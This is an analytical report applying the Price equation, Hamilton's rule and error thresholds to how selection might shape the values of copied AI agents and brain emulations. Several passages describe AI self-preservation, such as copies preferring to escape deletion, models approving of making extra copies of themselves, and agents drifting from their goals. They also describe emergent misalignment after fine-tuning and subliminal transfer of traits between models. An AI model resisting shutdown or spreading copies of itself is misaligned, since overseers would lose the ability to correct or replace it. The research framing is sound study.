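# How strongly selection would act on values when digital minds reproduce by copying

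## The question and the conditions for selection

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software, whether or not it is conscious. One kind is an AI agent, a program that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. Another would be a brain emulation, software that reproduces the working of a particular human brain closely enough to behave as that person would. Nobody has built a brain emulation yet. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes how it might be done by freezing a brain, slicing it, scanning the slices, and using a computer to reconstruct and run the network of neurons.

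Someone could copy either kind like a file, within seconds and almost without error. If so, will the values that lead to the most copying take over, and how fast? "Values" here means the lasting goals and preferences that guide what a mind does. They count as a trait, like height in animals, that can be more or less common in a population.

"Parent" and "child" fit software badly, so this report uses "template", "instance" and "lineage" instead. A template is the saved state from which an operator starts running copies. For a present-day AI model, it is the set of weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. Each running copy is an instance. A lineage is a template and all the copies and modified versions that descend from it.

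The idea that machines might evolve appeared within four years of *On the Origin of Species*. In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler predicted in *Darwin Among the Machines* that people would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people, as Boudry and Friederich recount in *The Selfish Machine*. The economist Robin Hanson wrote about the economics of brain emulation in 1994. In 2004 the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether free competition among emulations could eliminate the activities and experiences that make life worth having, and in 2010 Carl Shulman wrote about groups of emulations that might act as "superorganisms". Hendrycks (2023) argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that natural selection will apply to AI agents and will tend to make them selfish. Boudry and Friederich dispute this, arguing that intelligent designers do much of the selecting.

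### Lewontin's conditions, and a more exact version

The usual test for whether a population will evolve by natural selection comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles:

1. Individuals in the population differ from one another (variation).
2. The different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates (fitness differences).
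3. A parent's contribution to later generations correlates with its offspring's contribution (heredity).

The listed conditions don't require genes, and Lewontin pointed out that cultural inheritance would do as well as chromosomes. He also denied that selection requires scarcity. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster than the other. By this argument, selection among digital minds could begin before computers ran short, although people sometimes assume otherwise. The slower lineage's share of the population falls even when resources are plentiful, but scarcity determines whether its absolute numbers fall too.

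Hendrycks finds the conditions easy to meet for AI agents. The agents can differ in their goals and planning ability, developers can build new agents by customizing old ones, and the more accurate or adaptable agents are likely to spread further. That seems right as far as it goes, but the three principles are a low bar, and in some cases they give the wrong answer. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith went through a series of such cases, and several of them are more or less what one would expect software to produce. (The software examples below are new; the reasoning is his.)

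Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, observes that offspring must inherit the trait, whereas Lewontin's third principle requires them to inherit fitness itself. If a firm copies its politest assistants one month and picks assistants to copy at random the next, politeness becomes more common even though the polite copies have no advantage in the second month.

A measure of fitness for digital minds also has to count copies per unit of time, because the minds may copy themselves at very different speeds. Suppose two kinds of cell always split into exactly two, one kind every day and the other every two days. Counting offspring per individual gives them equal fitness. Yet the fast kind grows by a factor of 2 per day and the slow kind by a factor of √2, about 1.41, so before long nearly every cell is of the fast kind.

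Values can also spread by hitchhiking. When customers choose a template for its skill at accounting, its opinions about everything else are copied too, because copying a file copies all of it, even if those opinions played no part in the choice. Godfrey-Smith therefore requires that differences in the trait be part of the reason for the differences in reproduction, which also rules out changes that come from luck. This requirement is easy to neglect with digital minds. The fact that a value is common among much-copied minds does not by itself show that the value got them copied.

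Godfrey-Smith's own summary includes these corrections. It defines evolution by natural selection as change in a population due to variation among its members, where the variation causes different rates of reproduction and offspring inherit it. He also gives a stricter set of conditions for making predictions, which assumes that generations do not overlap. The trait must vary, it must covary with the number of offspring at least partly because it affects that number, and offspring must inherit it without a bias in one direction.

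The clause about bias is there to handle an example from the philosopher Robert Brandon. In Brandon's imaginary population, richer individuals have more offspring, and wealth is heritable (one extra unit in a parent predicts 0.74 of a unit in its offspring). But offspring also tend to be poorer than their parents, which exactly cancels the effect of richer individuals having more offspring. The population therefore stays the same even though it meets all of Lewontin's conditions.

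### The Price equation

Conditions that a population either meets or fails cannot give a speed. For that one needs the Price equation, named after George Price. Price (1970), in *Selection and Covariance*, announced a new mathematical treatment of selection in general, with genes as only one application. In the form most useful here the equation is:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

Here z is the trait, measured as a number for each mind, and z̄ is its average over the population. w is the number of copies a mind leaves in one round of copying, and w̄ is the average of w. Δz is the difference in z between a mind and the average of its copies. E is the average over all the original minds. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is the average of wz minus the product of w̄ and z̄. It is positive when minds with a high z tend to leave more copies and negative when they tend to leave fewer.

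The change in the average trait is the sum of two parts, one from some minds leaving more copies than others and one from copies differing from their originals. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, calls these parts selection and transmission. The average trait among the copies is E(w(z + Δz)) / w̄, because each mind is weighted by its number of copies. Subtracting z̄ and applying the definition of covariance gives the equation.

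Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, stresses that the equation groups descendants by their ancestor, not by their traits. A copy that somebody has edited beyond recognition still counts as a descendant of the mind it came from, and the edit counts as part of Δz.

Suppose a population has four minds, and let z be the percentage of its income that a mind spends on anything other than copying. The operator switches off the originals at the end of the round.

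| Mind | z of the original | Copies left (w) | z of each copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 20 | 2 | 20 |
| 4 | 30 | 1 | 30 |

The originals have an average z of 15 and leave 2 copies each on average. The products wz are 0, 20, 40 and 30, which average 22.5. Subtracting 2 × 15 gives a covariance of −7.5, and dividing by 2 gives a selection term of −3.75. Mind 1's copies also differ from their original. Suppose their first owner gave them a taste for concerts, so they spend 4% where the original spent nothing. Then w Δz is 12 for mind 1 and 0 for the others. The average is 3, and dividing by 2 gives a transmission term of 1.5. The total change is −2.25, so the average should fall from 15 to 12.75. As a check, the z values of the eight copies add up to 102, and 102 / 8 is 12.75.

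If the originals kept running, each would have to be counted among its own descendants. *Foundations of Ecological and Evolutionary Change* handles this by defining fitness as births minus deaths plus one, which includes survival as well as reproduction.

The transmission term includes w because a parent that reproduces little contributes little to the population's transmission bias (Frank 2011, *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*). Had the taste for concerts turned up in the single copy of mind 4, it would have added 0.5 to the average instead of 1.5. An edit to the most-copied template therefore moves the average far more than the same edit to a rarely copied one. If every copy in the example had come out 3.75 points above its original, the average would have stayed the same, as in Brandon's case.

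Gardner also shows, following Price, how to split the selection term. It equals the variance of the trait (how widely the minds differ) times the slope of fitness on the trait (how many copies, relative to the average, one more unit of the trait adds or removes). In the example, the variance is 125 and each extra percentage point of other spending reduces a mind's copies by 3% of the average number, and 0.03 × 125 gives the same 3.75 as before. If all the minds had the same z, as a million exact instances of one template would, the variance and therefore the selection term would be zero, no matter how fast they copied. The term is also zero if minds differ in their values but the differences don't affect how many copies they leave.

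Some biologists think the equation is empty. Gardner reports that van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer's joke that the way to win is to score more goals than the other side, which is true but unhelpful. Gardner replies that the equation was never a forecast and is useful because it defines selection in full generality. Frank, who had called it a mathematical tautology, says he meant that it states a formal equivalence between two expressions of the same thing, as much of mathematics does. Both replies are fair, but the critics have identified a limit. The equation converts w and Δz into a change over one round of copying, but it does not supply their values, and the numbers in the table above were made up. Calculating the change over a second round requires further assumptions about how many copies each mind will leave in that round.

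### What changes when reproduction is copying

Copying differs from human reproduction in generation time, cost and fidelity, and it involves no tradeoff between the quantity and quality of offspring. These differences affect different parts of the estimate, so summarizing them as "copying is fast" leaves out most of the important detail.

Generation time is the average time between when a copy is made and when further copies are made from it. Bostrom notes that humans take about 15 years to reach sexual maturity and that a couple can have about one child a year. A copied mind is an adult immediately, and Bostrom puts the potential doubling time of a population of emulations at days or less. Shorter generations increase the number of rounds of selection per year without changing either term of the equation, since both terms describe a single round. Generation time can also affect w if some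 lineages reproduce faster than others and copies are counted over a fixed period. Hendrycks relies on the same distinction when he argues that evolution depends on the number of generations, not on absolute time.

The cost of reproducing affects selection less directly. Raising a child takes years of effort, while a copy costs some storage and the rent of a computer to run on. Cheap copies raise w for every mind, and a uniform rise cancels out because the equation divides by w̄. But when money buys copies easily, how a mind uses its money starts to affect how many copies it leaves. Cost therefore affects the selection term by changing the slope of fitness on values.

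Copy fidelity is how closely a copy matches its original at the moment of copying. Human children mix the genes of two parents and pick up values from many other people. A file copy is nearly perfect, so the transmission term is close to zero and the full effect of selection carries over to the next round. But exact copying also limits further selection, because it produces no new differences to replace those that selection removes. Boudry and Friederich therefore describe the copying that evolution needs as high in fidelity but short of 100%.

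The quantity–quality tradeoff is the rule that more offspring leave fewer resources for each. Human parents with many children have less time and money per child, and past some point an extra child may not add to the number of grandchildren. The hundredth copy of a trained mind has all the training that the first had, so making more copies does not make each one less skilled. A strong desire for copies can therefore keep adding descendants at numbers where a strong desire for children would have stopped doing so. This again makes the selection term larger, as long as there are computers to run the copies on.

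### Lineages A and B

A hypothetical example with two lineages, A and B, illustrates the size of the effect. They compete for a fixed stock of 1,000 computers, each running one instance, and start with 500 each. Their instances are equally skilled and earn the same income. A spends all its income on copying, while B spends 5% on other things, such as art or charity, so B leaves 95 copies for every 100 that A leaves. Copying is exact, so the transmission term is zero.

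After one round B holds 95/195 of the stock, or 487 computers. The average share of income that goes to ends other than copying has dropped only slightly, from 2.5% to 2.44%. But the ratio of B to A shrinks by the same factor every round, to 0.95ⁿ after n rounds. B has about 37% of the computers after ten rounds and about 1% after ninety, which would take more than two thousand years if each round were a human generation.

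With unlimited hardware, both lineages could keep growing, and B would decline only as a share of the total, like the slower bacteria in Lewontin's broth. With a fixed stock of 1,000 computers, B loses a machine whenever A gains one, so B shrinks in number as well as in share.

The figure of 95 is an assumption, and a fragile one. It takes for granted that whatever B buys with its 5% does nothing for its earnings. If a little art made B's instances better at their jobs, the gap could close or even reverse. The example also leaves out anyone with the power to decide which lineage gets the computers. To get from A and B to a population that somebody might actually run, one has to replace the stipulated numbers with estimates, roughly in this order:

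1. Decide what counts as one reproducing unit, since w has to be a count of something: instances, templates, or whole groups of copies that act together.
2. Measure how faithfully values pass from a unit to its copies, which gives Δz.
3. Find out where differences in values come from and when they would run out, which gives the variance.
4. Estimate how much a given value changes the number of copies, which gives the slope.
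5. Adjust that slope for cheap copies and for the missing quantity–quality tradeoff.
6. Convert rounds of copying into calendar time.
7. Ask who chooses which minds to copy, because a chooser can reward values that would otherwise lose ground.
8. Compare the result with populations of programs and AI agents that researchers have observed.
9. Identify what would slow the process down or stop it.

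## Decide what counts as one reproducing unit

To use the Price equation, we have to count the copies of each mind, so we must first decide what counts as one mind. This seemed easy for Lineages A and B, because each computer ran one instance and all instances in a lineage spent their money the same way. A company that runs AI agents has weights on a disk, thousands of running instances, several sets of instructions that give the same weights different characters, and files of notes that agents carry from one task to the next. An operator can copy any of these without copying the others, and the company itself can grow or fail.

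Philosophers face a similar problem when they ask where the mind in a language model is, if there is one. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) consider several candidates, including the model (the abstract function that the weights define) and the physical instance (a piece of hardware that runs the model). Hardware makes a poor unit because one chip can serve many conversations at once, and a provider may process successive turns of one conversation in New York, Texas and California. Beckmann and Butlin favor the virtual instance, which is the model as it takes part in a single conversation on whatever hardware, along with two views that involve personas, the characters a model plays. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers prefers the thread of memory that holds a conversation together, even if a different model takes over halfway through.

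We can estimate selection without settling that debate. Selection can act on anything that leaves copies, as long as the copies keep whatever made it different. Viruses evolve, for example, though nobody thinks they have minds.

By that test, an instance often isn't a reproducing unit. When a customer starts a new conversation with a chatbot, the provider normally starts from the template, not from another customer's conversation, so the instances have no offspring. An instance does reproduce if the operator saves its current state and starts new instances from it. Owners of emulations would probably do that often, because much of a worker's value lies in what the worker has learned.

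The same weights can produce a patient tutor or a ruthless negotiator, depending on the instructions, so weights alone may not define a template. If two firms rent the same weights but write instructions that lead to different values, they are in effect running two templates. Counting copies of the weights would miss any competition between the two templates. It is safer to define a template as everything that fixes an instance's values at the start, which may include instructions and stored memories as well as weights.

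A prompt or memory file can also form its own lineage. Users can move it to a new model, and a persona that persuaded them to do so would spread even if nobody copied the weights. But the new model may act differently on the same file, so the values may be only partly preserved.

The largest candidate is the firm. Suppose a firm retires its model and trains a successor from scratch to the same specification. The old lineage of weights ends, but the values in the specification continue, and the firm's profits determine how many instances of the successor it can run. Selection is acting on firms and their specifications, and someone who tracked only the weights would wrongly conclude that the lineage of values had ended too.

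### A million instances or three templates

A million exact instances of one template give selection no variation to act on. Suppose each spends 5% of its income on things other than copying, and the operator deletes the half that earned least. The survivors had better luck or easier customers, but each still spends 5% of its income on those other things.

Now suppose there are three templates, each with a third of the instances.

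| Template | Share of income spent on other ends | Copies left per 100 instances |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100 |
| 2 | 5% | 95 |
| 3 | 10% | 90 |

After one round, the average among instances is (0 × 100 + 5 × 95 + 10 × 90) / 285, or about 4.82%, a fall of 0.18 points. Counting each template once would show no change, because the disk still holds three files with an average of 5%. Both counts are correct, but counting instances shows which values guide most of the minds in use, although selection can act only on the differences between templates.

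### Hamilton's rule for copies

So far each mind's values have affected only its own number of copies. They can also affect how many copies other minds leave, and for that biologists use Hamilton's rule, named after William Hamilton. A trait that makes its bearer help others spreads if

rb > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper loses, b is the number gained by those it helps, and r is their relatedness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* gives the original definition of r as the probability that helper and recipient have copies of the same gene from a shared ancestor. It is ½ for full siblings and ⅛ for full cousins.

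For exact copies, r is 1, so the rule becomes b > c. Suppose an instance gives up its computer, and with it the one copy it would have left, and its fellow copies leave two more as a result. The lineage gains one copy overall, whereas the same sacrifice for a human sibling would bring no net genetic gain (½ × 2 = 1). Animal bodies work on this principle. *Multicellularity in animals* explains that cells in a group of clones should give up their own reproduction whenever doing so increases the reproduction of the group.

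*The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule* derives the rule from the Price equation by letting an individual's fitness depend on its own genes and those of its social partners. The slope of fitness on the trait is then rb − c, but this slope has no effect if every mind is equally ready to sacrifice itself.

*Sperm Sociality* points out that biologists should measure relatedness, r, at the genes that drive the behavior in question, and that similarity across the whole genome is only a proxy. For copies, r therefore depends on whether both still have the disposition to help. Two copies that have spent a year in different jobs have few recent memories in common, different skills and perhaps different opinions, but their r for this purpose can be 1 if both still have that disposition. If somebody has edited it out of one copy, r can be low even when the two are otherwise almost identical.

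Relatedness also depends on the rest of the population. *The evolution of extraordinary self-sacrifice* gives the formula R = (Q − Q̄) / (1 − Q̄), where Q is the probability that helper and recipient share the trait through common descent and Q̄ is the same probability for two random members of the population. If divergence has lowered Q to 0.9 within a lineage and Q̄ is 0.5, then R is 0.8, and selection favors helping only if the recipient gains more than 1.25 times what the helper loses.

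The relevant population is the set of minds that compete with one another. If an owner reserves exactly 500 computers for lineage B, an instance that makes a sacrifice to help its fellow copies can only help them displace other fellow copies, so the lineage gains nothing. Q̄ among those competitors is 1.

Kinship is only one way to get the correlation the rule requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with organisms that meet in pairs. Two altruists get 11 offspring each, two selfish individuals get 5 each, and in a mixed pair the selfish one gets 20 and the altruist none. The selfish type always does better under random pairing, but altruists do better, by 11 to 5, when each type pairs only with its own. If half the population is altruistic, and some fraction of minds are guaranteed a partner of their own type while the rest pair at random, the altruists do better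 once that fraction passes 7/13, about 54%. So it may matter a good deal whether employers build teams from one template or mix several.

Still, copies won't necessarily want to sacrifice themselves. An emulation of someone who is afraid of dying would start out afraid of deletion, whatever r is. *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) gives some evidence of how easily such an attitude can change in AI models. The researchers fine-tuned five open-weight models on several ideas of what "I" refers to, using 1,200 short dialogues for each idea. The dialogues contained no preferences or value judgments. The researchers then described a plan to shut the model down and give its work to an identical deployment. The original models approved in 47% of the answers that reached a decision. Approval was 74% when the model had learned to identify with its weights or its model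 family, 84% with its preferences and 95% with its goal, but only 11% with its running process.

The models were answering hypothetical questions, with one training run per version, and their answers might not predict what an agent would do if it faced shutdown. Still, the results suggest that a developer could train models to accept being replaced, without waiting for generations of selection. In the same study, the models that identified with something that could be copied also approved of making an extra, unneeded copy of themselves in 42% to 53% of responses, compared with 15% for the original models.

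### Shulman's superorganisms

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Shulman argues that competition would favor superorganisms, which are groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for their shared aims.

People work much better at some times than at others, so an owner could save an emulation's state regularly and find the moment when it was most productive, say rested and free of distractions. Whenever a short task came up, the owner would start a copy from that state, let it do the task, and delete it to free the computer for the next copy. If a job required learning something first, the owner could save a new state after the learning and copy that instead. Shulman thinks this might multiply productivity severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour. But it requires deleting enormous numbers of short-lived copies,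 and copies that care mainly about themselves would rather escape.

That gain comes only once, and Shulman expects larger gains from experiments because their results accumulate. An owner could train thousands or millions of copies by different methods, test them all, use the best one as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. The owner could also alter the software to imitate the effects of drugs or neurosurgery. Most alterations would damage the mind, but a few might improve it. Some improvements would work only on the lineage that produced them, and the more of these a lineage accumulates, the harder it would be for other lineages to catch up.

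Saved states also help the owner keep copies loyal. The owner can test copies of one state in staged situations until its motives are clear. Experience might later change a copy's values, but a copy has little time to change if the owner soon replaces it with a fresh one. The superorganism can therefore have any number of members with the same values.

Shulman doesn't think the first such lineage would need unusual founders. He cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer favoured the view that the person dies. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept death. Even an emulation that cares only about its own future copies has a reason to make them care about each other. If A cares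 equally about its copies B and C, A does best when B and C look after one another.

Finally, lineages compete for computers. Once copying has pushed wages down to roughly the cost of running a mind, a lineage that is even modestly more productive can outbid the others. Shulman concludes that in an unregulated market, superorganisms of some sort could easily become most of the emulation population. In a seminar that January, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he made the same case for intelligent software in general.

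One detail complicates the idea that selection rewards copying as such. Shulman notes that a superorganism could hold back from making too many copies, to stop its own wages from collapsing, and spend the profits on more experiments. Over a few rounds it would seem less fit than a lineage that copied without limit. Over many rounds it might own most of the computers. (It could also use its internal trust to enforce treaties, so superorganisms might help to bring about the global coordination that would end the competition.)

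### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*, that shared values are harder to maintain and less useful than Shulman supposes. He observes that in both nature and human organizations, values match well within a single brain or team, but much less well across a species or a nation. Minds with identical values can still coordinate badly. In a large system whose parts adapt to different conditions, the values of the parts may drift too, and finding and correcting the differences might take a lot of resources.

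He also objects that brief copies of a single template are bad for innovation. Copies in different jobs learn different things, and what they learn may be hard to merge into one mind. The copy with the best average across all tasks may be much worse at each task than a specialist. As for loyalty, human minds have already evolved over a long time to work in loyal teams, so making them more loyal might weaken something else, such as mental agility.

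Hanson thinks most of the gains are available through property rights, contracts and trade. Before being copied, an emulation could agree that the copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay to live. Such agreements would select somewhat for minds that accept them peacefully, but probably much less strongly than needed to produce devotion to a superorganism.

Hanson is right about scale. Shulman shows that lineages of cooperative copies would do well, but gives little reason to expect one of them to absorb everything.

 

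His point about innovation is also sound, but how much it matters depends on how long the job lasts. Deleting a copy after an hour removes any drift in its values without anybody having to detect it. It also removes what the copy learned, which matters little for routine tasks and a great deal for research. Contracts are weak in a different way, because a copy that agreed to its terms yesterday may change its mind when the money runs out. A lineage whose members don't resist being shut down saves the expense of forcing them.

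In a note at the end of the post, Hanson says he expects all the workers in some range of tasks to be copies of one intensely trained emulation, and he grants that this would help them coordinate a bit better. That makes it sensible to count the trained template and its copies as one unit, even without the devotion that Shulman describes.

Hanson's later forecast also includes very large lineages. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, he expects people to scan only a few hundred human brains, or perhaps as many as a thousand, mostly from unusually productive people. The resulting emulations would form competing clans, each a lineage that starts from one person and grows to billions or even trillions of copies.

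### Selection within and between lineages

A cooperative lineage can still become selfish through what biologists call subversion from within. A selfish member of an altruistic group benefits from the others' sacrifices without making any itself, so its descendants take over the group.

Suppose lineage B in the running example instead puts its 5% into a common fund for training, and the training raises the number of copies each B instance can afford by 8%. B now leaves 95 × 1.08, or 102.6, copies for every 100 that A leaves, so B's share grows. But an instance of B that uses the training and keeps its 5% leaves 108. If operators copy running instances, the descendants of a single free rider among 500 will make up half of B after about 121 rounds, and the fund will shrink as they spread. If operators start every round from B's saved template, the free rider leaves no descendants and B keeps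 its advantage.

Animals have something close to a saved template because a body usually grows from a single cell. *Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity* reports that organisms whose cells can no longer live on their own have evolved only in groups that form by cell division, where all the cells are clones.

*Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles* directly compared the two ways of forming a group. Its 20 replicate populations of yeast included a "snowflake" type that grows in clonal clusters and a "floc" type whose cells clump together. Every day the researchers selected first for fast growth, which favors individual cells, and then for fast sinking, which favors large groups. The floc yeast improved almost entirely by growing faster, while the snowflake yeast improved mainly in traits that helped the group. The comparison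 with software is loose, because digital minds may be able to sign contracts and read each other's memories, but the mechanism requires only variation within groups and differences in copying.

The snowflake yeast also showed much more genetic drift (change due to chance), because each new group passed through a narrow bottleneck. Lineages of digital minds would have the same problem if there were only a few of them. Suppose A and B each have 500 instances, and luck makes the number of copies vary with a standard deviation of about 20% of its expected value. If luck affects each instance independently, it mostly averages out, and B beats A in a given round only about once in 26,000 times. If it affects a whole lineage at once, as a security flaw or a lawsuit would, B beats A about 43% of the time. A's accumulated advantage then takes around 32 rounds to match the typical effect of luck.

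With Hanson's upper figure of a thousand clans, half spending like A and half like B, the odds return to about one in 26,000, provided the clans are of equal size and have independent luck. With three templates, a single accident can outweigh many rounds of selection. In the table above, selection lowered the average by 0.18 points in a round. If the firm that owns template 1 goes bankrupt and deletes the file, later copying can't bring the template back, and the average jumps from 5% to 7.5%, about as far as fourteen rounds of selection would move it in the opposite direction.

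## Measure how faithfully values pass to copies

A lineage can leave many copies and still lose its values, because the copies may change. Copying the file can introduce errors, and experience or further training can alter a mind afterwards. For digital minds, almost all of the change happens after copying, so the error rate of file copying is a poor predictor of how long values last.

### Errors at the moment of copying

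Boudry and Friederich report that the machinery that copies DNA gets about one letter in 100,000 wrong, but proofreading and repair lower the final error rate in cells like ours to about one in ten billion or less. A human cell contains roughly six billion letters, so at that rate it picks up less than one lasting error per division on average.

Computers make errors too, for instance when a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory, but software can detect them with a checksum, a short number computed from the contents of a file. A program computes the checksum of both the original and the copy, and if the two numbers differ, it discards the copy and makes another. A random error has about one chance in four billion of going undetected with a 32-bit checksum, and about one in 10⁷⁷ with a 256-bit one. Many memory chips also store extra bits that are used to find and correct a flipped bit.

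Operators sometimes make inexact copies on purpose, for example by rounding a model's weights so that it runs on cheaper chips. For an emulation, the riskiest copy is the first one, from brain to file. Later copies are close enough to perfect that we can ignore the errors.

### The breeder's equation

Animal breeders predict the effect of a round of selection with a short formula:

R = h²S

S is the selection differential, the gap between the chosen parents' average and the whole population's. R is the response, how far the average moves in the next generation. h² is the heritability, the share of the differences in a trait that parents pass on. If a farmer breeds only from sheep whose fleeces are 1 kg heavier than average, and h² is 0.3, the next generation's fleeces should be 0.3 kg heavier.

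When we weight each parent by its number of offspring, S equals the selection term of the Price equation, which was −3.75 points for the four minds in the earlier table. For software, h² depends on which file the operator copies. Suppose the variance of 125 in that table is made up of 100 from differences between templates and 25 from habits the minds picked up at work. If the operator copies the running minds, the copies keep both, h² is 1, and the average falls by 3.75 points. If the operator copies the saved templates instead, the copies lose the habits, h² is 100/125, or 0.8, and the average falls by 3 points.

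The equation leaves out any tendency for copies to shift in one direction, such as the bias that kept average wealth constant in Brandon's imaginary population. To account for such a bias, we have to return to the Price equation and include its transmission term.

Copying also passes on combinations that sexual reproduction breaks up. Suppose an animal owes its success to ten genes that only work together. It has a single copy of each, on ten different chromosomes, and its partner has none of them. Each child gets each gene with probability ½, so about one child in a thousand gets all ten. This is why h² in the breeder's equation for animals mostly measures the effects of genes taken one at a time. A copied mind passes on the whole combination every time, so the combination's full effect counts as heritable.

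If patience and suspicion make a good negotiator only when they occur together, selection among copies can spread the two as a unit. But any bad habits in the same file will spread with them, and a useful value in one lineage will remain separate from a useful skill in another until somebody combines them.

### When change outruns selection

So far lineages A and B have copied themselves exactly. Now suppose that a fraction u of A's copies end up spending like B, perhaps because their first owners retrained them, and that none of B's copies end up spending like A. Let s be B's disadvantage, 0.05, and let q be B's share of the computers. For every copy that an A mind leaves, a B mind leaves 1 − s, so the average mind leaves 1 − sq. Only a fraction 1 − u of A's copies still spend like A, so A's share stops changing when 1 − u equals 1 − sq, which gives q = u/s.

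| Share of A's copies that turn into B each round (u) | B's share in the long run | A's share after 90 rounds, starting from half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 99% |
| 0.001 | 2% | 97% |
| 0.01 | 20% | 79% |
| 0.05 | 100% | 15% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 0.3% |

If one copy in a thousand changes (u = 0.001), selection never eliminates B, and B minds permanently occupy about 20 of the 1,000 computers. If at least one in twenty changes (u ≥ 0.05), A disappears, even though A minds still leave more copies than B minds do.

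This is a simple case of the error threshold, a limit that the chemist Manfred Eigen derived in 1971 for self-copying molecules. Let σ be the number of copies the best type leaves for each copy its rivals leave, and let Q be the fraction of the best type's copies that are accurate. The best type survives only if σQ is greater than 1. For A, σ is 100/95 and Q is 1 − u, which gives the same limit of u = 0.05.

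In Eigen's version, values with more parts need more accurate copying. If a value depends on L separate parts, and each part has a chance ε of changing, then Q is (1 − ε)ᴸ and L can't exceed roughly (ln σ)/ε. With a thousand parts, A's 5% advantage can offset a chance of change of up to about 1 in 20,000 per part, which is far higher than the error rate of file copying.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that copies change only from A to B. If 5% of B's copies also turned into A each round, A would settle at about 61% of the computers instead of disappearing. So to estimate how long a value will last, we need to know how many copies change each round and which way they tend to change.

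### Changes while a copy works

A language model's weights normally stay fixed while it works, but its context changes. The context is the text the model reads, which includes its instructions, the conversation so far and a record of its own actions.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) put AI agents in charge of a simulated hedge fund and told them to maximize profit, while messages and news pushed them to cut emissions instead. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, drifted from its goal over 30 steps, but seven newer models and variants, all from 2025, showed almost no drift.

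The researchers then gave the newer models the full history of a GPT-4o-mini run that had drifted and had them continue it for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had kept to the goal on their own, now drifted. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. In another test, the researchers changed the goal in an agent's instructions after 15 steps but kept its history, and Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch to the new goal.

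So copying an agent together with its history can pass on a change in its goals, and editing the instructions may not undo that change. The size of the effect is uncertain. Each stock-trading experiment used only ten runs per model, and a similar test in a simulated emergency room suggested that the effect varies a lot with the setting.

Agents that work for longer than their context allows have to summarize what has happened, and the summaries can distort it. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates how repeated rewriting could turn a user's mild preference into a strong one. However, *Drift No More?* (2025) measured how far models strayed from their instructions over many turns of conversation and found that the drift tended to level off. A value that drifts a little and then stops would survive much better than the constant u in the table implies.

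### Changes from fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. It changes the model's weights but usually preserves most of what the model learned before. *Inherited Weights* (2026) argues that models fine-tuned from a common ancestor inherit its knowledge, cultural defaults and spread of opinions, because all of these come from the original training. But a small change to the weights can have a broad effect on behavior.

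In the best-known example, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code (recounted in Nadaf, 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*). When the researchers presented the same kind of code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared, so the bad code alone can't explain it. The effect, which they called emergent misalignment, showed up in 20% of answers to eight selected questions, but in only 6% of answers to 48 questions fixed in advance.

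Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got similar results from training on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and from reinforcement learning, where the model receives only a score for each answer rather than examples to imitate. Somebody who only wants to teach a model a narrow task can therefore end up with a copy that has different values.

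Such changes may be uncommon. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models showed it consistently, both with more than 200 billion parameters. The effect also tended to appear late in training. On average, the models that developed it had already learned 93% of the task by the last checkpoint before it appeared, so stopping training early would often prevent it. Nadaf tested a 14-billion-parameter model and found no sign in its answers that the code with security holes did more harm than the security-course version.

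None of these percentages estimates u. The 20% is a share of one model's answers, whereas u is a share of copies and depends on how many owners fine-tune their copies and what they fine-tune them on. If owners fine-tune one copy in ten each round and one in a hundred of those ends up with B's values, u is 0.001 and A keeps 98% of the computers. If they fine-tune every copy and one in ten ends up with B's values, u is 0.1 and A disappears.

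Changes from fine-tuning can also be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment that the bad code had caused, so an operator who checks and repairs copies could return many of them to the original values. It is much less clear that instilling good values early could prevent the change. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that four models whose values were shaped during their original training all still became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning on bad advice.

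### Training a successor on a model's outputs

A developer can also pass on values without copying any weights, by training a new model (the student) on text written by an older one (the teacher). Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that the student could pick up more than what is in the text. They called this subliminal learning.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, for example, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard answers that contain anything but numbers and fine-tune a student model on the rest. When they ask the student for its favorite animal, it sometimes says cats, although it has never seen the instruction.

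Part of the explanation is a theorem by Cloud and colleagues. If a student and teacher start from the same weights, a small enough step toward imitating the teacher on any data can't move the student away from the teacher, as measured by the teacher's training objective.

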